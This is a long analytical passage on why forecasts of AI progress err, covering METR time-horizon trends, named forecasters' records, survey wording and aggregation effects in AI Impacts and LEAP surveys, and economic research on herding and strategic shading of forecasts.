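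The data can also change after someone has made a forecast. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that METR's update of January 29, 2026 raised Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes and shortened the post-2023 doubling time from 165 to 131 days. Extending the trend for a year from Opus 4.5 would have given about 22 hours before the update and 37 after it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the new version among the reasons for changing a forecast that looks much further ahead. That forecast is for when AI will be so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months.

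Over a year, errors in the starting level matter less than errors in the assumed rate of progress. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that capping the length of tasks at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10–15%. A forecast built on the lower horizons would fall by the same proportion, whereas the fastest trend in the table gives a horizon 3.3 times as long as the slowest does.

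### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra considered these trends when making the January 14 forecast. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, equivalent to doubling every five months, because growth might recently have sped up. Doubling every 3.5 months would have given about 47 hours, above even the forecast's 80th percentile of about 40.

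Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. To reach 24 hours by the end of the year, the horizon would have to double only once in the remaining ten months. If it doubled every seven months, as it used to, it would reach 32 hours, and if it doubled every 3.5 months, it would reach 87 hours.

The measurement, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, was too imprecise to settle the matter. At 5.3 hours, Opus 4.6 would have been hardly better than its predecessor, and 24 hours would have remained a sensible median. Cotra also relied on other evidence. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though these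 tasks were unusually well specified.

On March 5 Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year if METR could still measure it. Reaching that from 12 hours requires doubling about every 3.3 months, so Cotra was now assuming the fast trend, after only leaning toward it in the earlier forecast. Cotra also saw a reason for growth to accelerate. People can divide most month-long software projects into smaller parts, so a system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to manage far longer ones by delegating the parts. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they're working on.

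Cotra gave up on the January forecast although no measurement above 24 hours had contradicted it. By March, there was strong but indirect evidence that the rate of progress it assumed was wrong. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original plot ended with Claude Mythos in May, by which time the tests could barely measure the best models.

### Splitting the difference

Todd writes that in early 2025 no one could tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend. Todd's forecasts were often about halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025. The best score on LiveCodeBench Pro had also passed Todd's end-of-2026 forecast of 23% by then. By the end of 2025 Todd was basing forecasts on the faster trend, and these later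 forecasts were more accurate.

If two trends are equally likely, it is reasonable to forecast halfway between them, since the forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. But the same trend drives many benchmarks, so if the faster one holds, all the halfway forecasts turn out too low together, even if the forecaster had no bias at the start. The mistake Todd admits to is giving too little weight to a third possibility, that progress would accelerate further.

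Others expected a slowdown more firmly. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a seven-month doubling time by 2027. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) says its author had expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be a good deal faster because several models had beaten expectations. The author had also expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. A single growth rate for "software" would therefore have hidden most of the progress on that kind of work.

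### Judging by how hard a task is for people

Some forecasters don't use a trend and instead judge how hard the tasks are, as several respondents to the AI Digest survey did for Cybench. Epoch AI couldn't tell how they had turned those judgments into numbers. Converting the forecasts to logits shows the rate of progress they implied. The table gives the change in logits over 2025, measured from the scores first listed in the survey.

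| Benchmark | Starting score | Change in the median forecast | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Respondents expected the least progress on Cybench, but it advanced as fast as OSWorld and faster than SWE-bench Verified. Difficulty was only one of the reasons they gave for expecting this, though, and the benchmark is small. The final score of 82% was 32 of 39 tasks, according to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, so the 20-point error amounts to about eight tasks. The actual changes across the four benchmarks range from 1.2 to 3.5 logits, so no single logit rate would have worked for all of them either.

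Judging by difficulty can also produce forecasts that are too high. Roughly a quarter of FrontierMath's problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. In 2025, an analyst at Epoch AI reasoned that a system that could solve most of the graduate problems might score close to 75%. The actual score was 40.7%. The levels describe difficulty for mathematicians, and they didn't cleanly separate the problems AI systems could solve from those they couldn't.

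Cotra's forecasts for 2026 included a similar mismatch. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to organize a child's birthday party by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of writing a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal would publish. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) rated the party forecast unclear because no one had publicly shown an AI system organizing one. AI seemed to have met the intent of the mathematics milestone, since agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, though they might still have been unable to write the papers well enough. Overall, milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than Cotra had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics roughly on track.

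### Trends that bend

A forecaster who always extends the fastest recent trend will overshoot when it slows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and computing power for the rest. On that estimate, if computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, time horizons would double about every 285 days instead of every 131. The plausible range for the algorithms' share is 31–71%, which puts the doubling time between 185 and 423 days. The slowdown could be larger, because researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

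*METR Time Horizons* gives a more specific reason to expect progress to slow. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. That pace was possible only while reinforcement learning used a small share of their computing power. Commenters on the post thought the 80% horizon had already returned to its earlier growth rate after OpenAI's o3, and suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

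The 50% time horizon measurements from early 2026 show no clear slowdown. Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours in March was three times that of Opus 4.5, released about four months earlier. At the low end of the interval, 8.5 hours, the horizon would still have been doubling about every six months, so a return toward the older trend was possible but not the most likely interpretation.

In the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025, Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but still finished third of 421. The survey's other overestimates, on FrontierMath after o3 and on SWE-bench Verified, arose partly because forecasters assumed a steep rise would continue at the same rate.

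### How well the record fits

Some forecasters get the shape of the growth curve right but assume too low a rate. Hypermind's 2021 forecasts for MATH are close to a straight line on the logit scale, rising by 0.6 to 0.7 a year from 2021 to 2025. The actual score rose by 2.6 logits in the first year and 0.8 in the second. The AI Digest respondents who expected revenue to double or triple also assumed exponential growth at too low a rate. The LEAP public's forecasts for FrontierMath instead look like a straight line in percentage points, rising by four to six points a year from 2025 to 2030, which is what we would expect if forecasters mainly failed to grasp exponential growth.

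If forecasters assume too low a rate of progress, their errors should grow the further ahead they forecast, because the error compounds. This fits the AI Digest forecasts for one year ahead, which were mixed, and the LEAP experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030, which scores had passed by September 2026. The same assumption should lead forecasters to overestimate progress when it slows, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. It explains AI researchers' 2054 date for a famous mathematical problem less well, because they had no series of past results to extend.

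LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026 best fit the explanation that forecasters assume an older, slower rate of progress. The record for the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. Doubling every seven months, the trend METR published in March 2025, would take it to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, and doubling every 3.5 months would take it to about eight. The experts' and superforecasters' medians were both within about 0.1 hours of the seven-month projection, though they may not have calculated it.

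## How question wording and survey methods shift forecasts

The way organizers run a survey can also make its forecasts of AI progress too slow or too fast. Organizers have to define the event, ask for a date or a probability, choose which background figures to show, and combine hundreds of answers into one curve. Each choice can change the published result even if no respondent's opinion changes.

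Wording can cause two problems. If a question is unclear, people interpret it differently and their answers spread out, but the median may hardly change. Other wording shifts most answers in the same direction. Surveying more people makes the average more precise in both cases, but it doesn't correct that shift.

Survey organizers can measure how much a question's wording shifts forecasts by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. AI Impacts does this in its surveys of AI researchers, and also asks test respondents to think aloud while answering draft questions. Even so, AI Impacts says experts' inconsistent answers across versions are one of the survey's most serious limitations.

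### Every task and every occupation

In 2023, 1,714 researchers estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 estimated the date of full automation of labor, "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do each occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore jobs or tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

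In all three surveys, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was more than 60 years later than the date for every task. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, or at most slightly later.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
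|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 gap between the two groups' dates is about five times the 13-year shift in the date for every task between 2022 and 2023. The groups disagreed much less about the earliest plausible dates, with one giving a 10% chance by 2027 for every task and the other a 10% chance by 2037 for every occupation.

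Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Respondents may not think of an occupation as a set of tasks. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

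The instruction about science probably explains only part of the gap. Adamczewski (2024) calculates in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the average curve gives an 80% chance of automating every task by 2110. That chance would fall to 50% only if respondents saw nearly a 40% chance of a disruption that prevented automation altogether. A more likely cause seems to be that respondents think about the last occupation to be automated, and so about the hardest case, just before the main question. Organizers could test this by asking the group that forecasts tasks to name the hardest task first.

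Another part of the survey suggests that the forecast for tasks is closer to what researchers believe than the forecast for occupations. Researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had advanced toward human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same average pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years they gave for every task than to the 93 years they gave for every occupation. The 19-year estimate may be too long, because 60% of researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

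### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts asks about dates in two forms. In the fixed-year form, respondents say how likely an event is within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probability form, they say how many years it will take for the event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Each person gets the same form throughout the survey. Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers whichever form they get, so a person who would put the 50% date 20 years away should also give a 50% chance within 20 years.

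The table shows the median answers about every task in 2023, as Adamczewski reports them.

| Years ahead | Fixed-probability form | Fixed-year form |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | not asked |
| 10 | not asked | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | not asked | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | not asked |

The raw medians give the event a 50% chance within 20 years in one form of the question and within 40 in the other. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap, 17 years compared with 34, when they used fitted curves instead. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. If AI Impacts had used only one form, it would have published a date of about 2040 or about 2057, depending on which it used.

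In both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, respondents forecast later dates when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year it would reach a given probability. The same gap appears for narrower questions. When asked about given years, the median respondent put a 50% chance on machines being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. When asked for the year the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents answered 2043 or earlier.

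The fixed-probability form may produce earlier dates because it leaves no easy way to answer "never." But AI Impacts let people type any number, and some typed very large ones. The average answer for how long it would take until every occupation had a 50% chance of being automatable was about 784,000 years. People who doubted that this would ever happen could therefore give a very late date, which would count toward the median like any other late answer.

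The gap doesn't appear in every survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel things. It found no significant difference between the fixed-year and fixed-probability forms, perhaps because differences at near and distant dates partly canceled out. In the fixed-year form, the median researcher gave a 25% chance by 2034, slightly more than the other form implied, but only a 70% chance by 2100, whereas the median date for a 90% chance in the fixed-probability form was 2100. According to the study, the fixed-probability forecasts may have been too early because that form had no option for "never". The effect of the form may therefore depend on the subject and on which years the organizers choose.

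Estimates of very low probabilities can depend on whether people answer in percentages or odds. AI Impacts describes a 2023 study in which one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the probability of human extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the usual question. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem for its own survey, because it knows of only one study that found the effect, and because someone who meant one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than the survey's median of 5%. Most forecasts of AI progress in the record are well above the range where this could matter.

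### Questions that a panel will settle

Some questions about AI progress have no measurement that could settle them. LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms every human software engineer. In the slow scenario, AI is a widely useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The moderate scenario falls in between.

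People may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest, so the organizers plan to ask LEAP's panelists and count their votes as the result. Survey respondents predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. LEAP uses the same method for some other questions, such as how many of its experts will consider a particular weakness of AI a serious limitation.

Murphy and colleagues originally reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Forum user Yarrow Bouchard noticed that respondents had predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. The pseudonymous writer titotal explained why this matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

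Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 90% of panelists to vote for "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to do so if it isn't. The average expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the median of the expert's forecast. Neither answer equals the 23% probability that the expert believes.

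Respondents probably interpreted the question in different ways. With the scenario descriptions, the question was three and a half pages long, and it didn't repeat at the end what people were supposed to predict. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a whole survey of five or six questions. One superforecaster, David Mathers, later said he had misread the question. A footnote in the report also described it incorrectly, as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

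Because of this confusion, we don't know what the 23% means. If respondents ignored the wording and gave their own probabilities, the original report happened to be right. If they answered the question as worded and expected some panelists to vote for the wrong scenario, they probably thought rapid progress was less than 23% likely. But if they expected many panelists not to call progress rapid even when it was, they could have thought it was more than 23% likely. The original report is therefore more likely to have overstated the experts' optimism about AI progress than to have understated it.

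The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's Ezra Karger defended asking experts to predict the panel's answers, saying that a question about people's own opinions can't be scored for accuracy. He also argued that even an expert who would call any outcome rapid can usefully predict what other experts will say.

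titotal replied that the answer still mixes two beliefs. An expert who predicts a 50% share may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognize it, or may simply think that panelists vote at random. The proposed solution is to ask for the expert's own probability first and then ask separately about the panel. This makes the survey longer, but it records what experts believe and still gives the organizers something to score. Both sides agreed that a flaw in one of 18 questions doesn't undermine the rest of the report.

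Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It included household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher, while the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Calling this much progress "slow" could lead people to expect more. However, respondents who expected less could still choose the slow scenario, since they only had to pick the closest match. The objection is weaker for intellectual work than for robots, because by November 2026 AI was already doing far more than assisting mathematicians.

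### Outdated starting figures

Survey organizers often show respondents the latest value of what they are forecasting. If that value is too low and respondents multiply it by the growth they expect, their forecasts will be too low by the same proportion. The outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey for 2025 would have lowered every forecast made this way by 27%.

The same survey first listed the best score on SWE-bench Verified as 55%. The organizers updated the figure several weeks later, after OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 71.7%. Epoch AI found that some people who gave lower forecasts seemed to have started from 55%. Even so, the median forecast of 88% was too high. It implied a rise of 16 points from o3's score, but the actual rise was 9. An outdated figure can therefore make a forecast more accurate if it offsets an error in the other direction.

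LEAP had a similar problem with the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. Panelists saw a figure of 2% from an early version of a study. A later version put the share for November 2024 at between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues used the midpoint, 4.1%. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the figure they saw but only a little over four times the revised one. If they had expected ninefold growth from 4.1%, they would have forecast 37%. The outdated figure probably could not have lowered the median by more than this difference of 19 percentage points, because some panelists will have estimated the 2030 percentage directly instead of a growth rate.

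This could also explain why most of the forecasters Todd compared expected only 4% for the end of 2025, when the result was 5.7%. Their forecast was for a slight decline over the year on the revised figures, but for a doubling if they started from 2%, as LEAP's panelists did.

### Combining answers into one curve

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The organizers fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, then average the curves into one forecast. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match all three answers exactly. Adamczewski found some poor fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But curves that matched every answer exactly produced almost the same combined forecast, so poor fits don't explain the survey's results.

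The method of averaging matters much more. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. If five people give 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 90% for 2040, their mean is 31% but their median is 5%. A few high probabilities raise the mean above the median for early years, while people who still give low probabilities lower it below the median for distant years. Using the median instead therefore gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

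Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses the median and weights the questions about tasks and occupations equally. The first two rows below use AI Impacts' method. The 50% date for every occupation differs slightly from the published 2116 because Adamczewski recalculated it.

| Question | Averaging method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
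| Every occupation | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore support a 50% date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether it is taken over years or probabilities. A disadvantage of the mean is that it almost ignores differences between very low probabilities. The mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and changing the 1% to 0.1% only lowers it to about 5%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the same change lowers the result from 3.2% to 1.0%, but that method fails here because many respondents give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%.

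Adamczewski is much more confident about showing how widely the respondents disagreed. In a quarter of the fitted curves, the probability of full automation by 2048 was below 1%, and in another quarter it was above 60%. AI Impacts' charts include a narrow 95% band that readers can mistake for this range of opinion. The band shows only how much the average would vary if AI Impacts repeated the survey with another sample of researchers. It doesn't include the effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks, which moves the average by decades.

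Readers also rarely see both dates. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the date for every task, and the seventh also gave the date for every occupation. This makes researchers' forecasts look earlier in the literature than they would if people cited both dates.

LEAP usually reports the median of its experts' median forecasts, which is less sensitive to the averaging method. For example, the panel forecast what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI. The median of the experts' medians was 25%, while combining all their distributions into one gave a median of 22.8%. The range changed more, from 10–43% using the experts' typical 25th and 75th percentiles to 8.4–53.8% using those of the combined distribution. Murphy and colleagues warn that combining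 well-calibrated forecasts in this way can produce a poorly calibrated one.

Across LEAP questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, differences between forecasters accounted for 51% of the variation, and each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Some of that 51% may come from different interpretations of the questions rather than different expectations about AI. A survey can't separate interpretations from expectations if it gives every forecaster the same version of a question.

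### Which versions came closer to the outcome

No one yet knows whether the question about tasks or the one about occupations gave the better forecast, because machines can't yet do all tasks or all occupations. For narrower tasks, AI Impacts publishes dates that combine the fixed-year and fixed-probability forms. The fixed-probability form usually gives earlier dates, so it was probably more accurate than the fixed-year form about the Putnam mathematics contest and less accurate about folding laundry.

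The fixed-probability form of the question would not have made the 2054 forecast for AI solving a famous mathematical problem accurate. For AI that can do every task, that form gave a date 17 years away, compared with 24 years for the combined result. If the same ratio applied to the mathematical problem, the form would have given about 2045. AI solved such a problem in 2026, so the form of the question would account for only about nine of the 28 years by which the forecast missed.

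LEAP's experts gave only a 60% chance by 2040, even though their question, which used the fixed-year form, also counted substantial help from AI.

Wording explains even less of the LEAP experts' error on FrontierMath, because the survey gave them the correct record and asked them to predict a test score rather than judge how advanced AI would be.

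## Reputation, herding and incentives to shade a forecast

Forecasters may understand a question and still not report their honest best estimate, because forecasts affect careers. Someone who expects rapid progress in AI may prefer to publish a figure closer to everyone else's, which economists call herding. Economists have studied herding mostly among company managers, economic forecasters and stock analysts, and have also found people who do the opposite and exaggerate their disagreements.

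### Why forecasters follow others

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who decide in turn whether to invest and who want to look able. Suppose the first manager invests, but the second has private information suggesting the investment is bad. In the model, able managers tend to receive the same information, so agreement is a sign of ability. If the second manager also invests and loses money, observers may conclude that the same evidence misled two able people. A manager who refuses and turns out to be wrong looks like a poor judge. The second manager therefore copies the first and ignores the private information.

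Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment* (2000) showed that managers can herd in this model even if the able ones don't receive similar information. The first manager's decision is evidence, and it can outweigh the second manager's own information.

In 2006, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed why a forecaster might shade a number even with no one to copy. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen explain the reasoning in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2011). If public evidence points to a benchmark score of 40, a forecaster's private evidence points to 60, and the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 50. Readers who assume the forecaster is honest can work backward from 50 to the private evidence of 60, and they will later judge the forecaster by how close 60 was to the result. But the forecaster expects a result near 50, and would look better informed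 if readers thought the private evidence had pointed to 50. Reporting 45, halfway between 40 and 50, gives them that impression.

Readers who understand this incentive won't assume the 45 is the forecaster's true estimate. If forecasters care only about their reputations, they can credibly reveal whether their private evidence is above or below the public expectation, but not by how much.

The incentive to shade a forecast disappears when there is no public information to shade it toward. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, though they also behaved in ways it doesn't predict. But in field studies reviewed by Marinovic and colleagues, analysts herded more when uncertainty was greater and when they forecast further ahead. So it is unclear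 whether the great uncertainty about AI makes herding more or less likely.

### Why some forecasters exaggerate

If only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, staying close to the consensus is a poor strategy. A forecaster's honest estimate of 50 has the best chance of being exactly right, but many rivals will have chosen similar numbers and would share the prize. Moving a little further toward the forecaster's private evidence, to 52 for example, hardly reduces the chance of winning and leaves fewer people to share with.

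Laster, Bennett and Geoum showed in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that the desire for publicity can lead forecasters with the same beliefs to publish different forecasts. In their model, if forecasters care only about publicity for being right, their forecasts spread out to match the probabilities of the outcomes. If there is a 10% chance that the economy will grow by 1%, a tenth of them will predict 1%.

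"Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts" compares its model with 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth from the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, published between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain the most from publicity, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for planning, differed by 0.37. The consensus was more accurate than 37 of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare.

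In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. The University of Chicago Magazine reports that their forecasts of economic growth moved 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus with every ten years of experience. Most of the change came from 11 people who had founded consulting firms in their own names, while the forecasts of people who stayed with one employer changed little.

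Lamont used forecasts from a *Business Week* survey that published forecasters' names. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) examined a survey that keeps names confidential, found results that contradicted Lamont's, and attributed the conflict to a difference in the surveys' methods. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous survey were even more scattered than those in a survey with names, although no one gains publicity from an anonymous forecast. This counts against anonymity as the explanation for the conflict, but forecasters often send the same numbers to both surveys, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

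Marinovic and colleagues cite research finding that stock analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than those that stayed close to the consensus. A forecast far from the consensus therefore isn't necessarily a bid for attention.

Neither motive explains why a whole group would err in one direction. In the theory, forecasters' private evidence is as likely to be above the public expectation as below it, so their shading or exaggeration cancels out in the average. Yet the *Business Week* forecasts from 1972 to 2004 predicted average growth of 2.7%, when the actual average, after later revisions to the data, was 3.2%. Marinovic and colleagues estimate that these forecasters did the opposite of herding, giving their private information a weight of 0.27 when 0.13 would have been most accurate.

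### When herding makes a whole group wrong

A simple formula shows when herding can produce a directional error:

report = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × consensus

The weight a forecaster gives the consensus, w, is 0 for someone who honestly reports their own estimate and 1 for someone who just copies the consensus. Suppose three people privately expect scores of 50, 60 and 70, and each gives a weight of 0.4 to the group's average of 60. They report 54, 60 and 66. The spread shrinks by 40%, so the group looks more united than it is, but the average is still 60.

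The result is different if people shade toward last year's published average. In the next table, w is again 0.4, and the average private estimate rises by 10 points a year.

| Year | Average private estimate | Published average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 2 | 50 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 60 | 53.8 | 6.2 |

The gap grows because each published average already includes the previous year's shading. If private estimates rise by g points a year, the gap approaches wg/(1 − w), or 6.7 points here. With a weight w of 0.5, the published forecasts would eventually lag private estimates by a full year. If private estimates were falling, the published average would be too high.

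In LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026, the superforecasters' median for the 80% time horizon was 3.5 hours, very close to the 3.4 hours that METR's older trend implied. It is much more likely that they believed progress would be slow than that they expected fast progress and shaded their forecasts toward the older figure. If they had privately expected the 8 hours implied by the faster trend, they would have had to give the older figure a weight of 0.98 to arrive at 3.5. Even if they had privately expected 6 hours, as Todd did, the weight would have been 0.96.

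An average of honest forecasts can look like herding. In the earlier example, public evidence points to 40. If 20 forecasters each also have separate, equally reliable private evidence and the true result is 60, their private evidence will average about 60. But each forecaster gives the public figure half the weight, so their average forecast is about 50. Someone who saw all the evidence would give the public figure only 1/21 of the weight and forecast about 59. AI forecasters share much of their evidence, so averaging their forecasts probably loses less accuracy. This effect causes a persistent error in one direction only if the public figure keeps missing on the same side.

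People may also be wrong about what the consensus is. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist and how their peers would answer. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Comparing the experts' predictions of their peers' answers with the actual answers can reveal a misjudged consensus, but it can't show whether anyone changed a forecast to fit. The survey probably overrepresented people who consider such systems likely or important, and its subject is very different from benchmark scores.

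If AI forecasters underestimated how much progress their peers expected, herding could make their forecasts too low even if nobody relied on outdated figures. Suppose they privately expect an average score of 60 but think their peers expect 50. If they give that mistaken belief a weight of 0.4 and their own estimates a weight of 0.6, the published average would be 56. They would then think their peers expect 56, and if their private estimates stayed the same, the next average would be 58.4. Misjudging peers' opinions therefore better explains an error in a first survey than one that lasts through several rounds.

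### A test for herding

Similar forecasts don't prove herding, because people who read the same news often agree. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) presents a test that allows for shared information and checks whether outcomes tend to fall on one particular side of the forecasts.

An analyst might privately expect 60 when the consensus is 50. If the analyst reports 60, the result is equally likely to be higher or lower. With a standard deviation of 10, the result would exceed the forecast 66% of the time if the analyst shaded it to 56, and fall below it 66% of the time if the analyst exaggerated and reported 64.

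The test measures the share of forecasts above the consensus that were higher than the result, and the share of those below it that were lower. The average of the two shares should be 0.5 for honest forecasters, less for those who herd and more for those who exaggerate.

Averaging the two shares protects the test against surprises that affect everyone. If an unexpected boom raises all the results, the first share might fall to 0.3 while the second rises to 0.7, leaving the average at 0.5. For the same reason, a group that underestimates AI progress every year could still score 0.5, so the test can detect herding but not an underestimate shared by the whole group.

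Bernhardt and colleagues found that financial analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus instead of herding. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) found the same in Germany, where about 60% of earnings forecasts missed the result on the side away from the consensus. If forecast errors followed a bell curve, this would mean analysts exaggerated by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

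Other methods give different answers. In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Jegadeesh and Kim (2007) found that share prices reacted more strongly to buy or sell recommendations far from the consensus, as we would expect if investors knew that analysts usually stay close to it. *Do financial analysts herd* used changes in the number of analysts as a natural experiment and found strong evidence of an incentive to herd. Analysts' behavior may depend on whether they are forecasting earnings or recommending shares, and the results for earnings also depend on the test.

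None of this shows whether AI forecasters herd. To apply the test to them, a researcher would need each person's forecast, the consensus that person could see at the time, and the result. Median forecasts aren't enough, and few AI questions have resolved, all of them closely related. An experiment would give clearer evidence. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* randomly varied what information people could see when they forecast company earnings, to isolate the effect of herding. A forecasting site could do the same for AI questions by hiding the crowd's estimate from some users.

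### When one kind of error costs more

Chen and Jiang found in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* that analysts gave too much weight to their private information overall. They did so more when it made their forecast more favorable to the company than the consensus, and sometimes gave it too little weight when it made the forecast less favorable. This pattern could shift a whole group's average forecast, and it suggests that the analysts had more to gain from optimism than from pessimism.

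The best response to unequal costs is easy to calculate. Suppose an academic loses three times as much from each point by which a forecast of a benchmark score is too high as from each point by which it is too low. Let F be the probability that the result will be below the forecast. Raising the forecast by one small step adds 3 units of cost with probability F and saves 1 unit with probability 1 − F. The academic should keep raising it until the two balance:

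3F = 1 − F, so F = 1/4

The best report is therefore the 25th percentile of the academic's private distribution. If that distribution is a bell curve with a median of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the academic should report 53.3. The result will be higher than this forecast three times out of four, even though the academic's private beliefs are unbiased. If the forecast is of a date, the cautious answer is a later one, so the academic should report the 75th percentile.

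Forecasters should shade more when they are more uncertain. With a standard deviation of 20, the academic should report 46.5. Long-range forecasts would therefore be more biased than short-range ones. The same pattern would appear if forecasters assumed too low a rate of progress, so we can't use it to determine which explanation is right. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found a similar problem with standard tests of rationality, in which a rational forecaster can look irrational if errors in one direction are penalized even slightly more than errors in the other.

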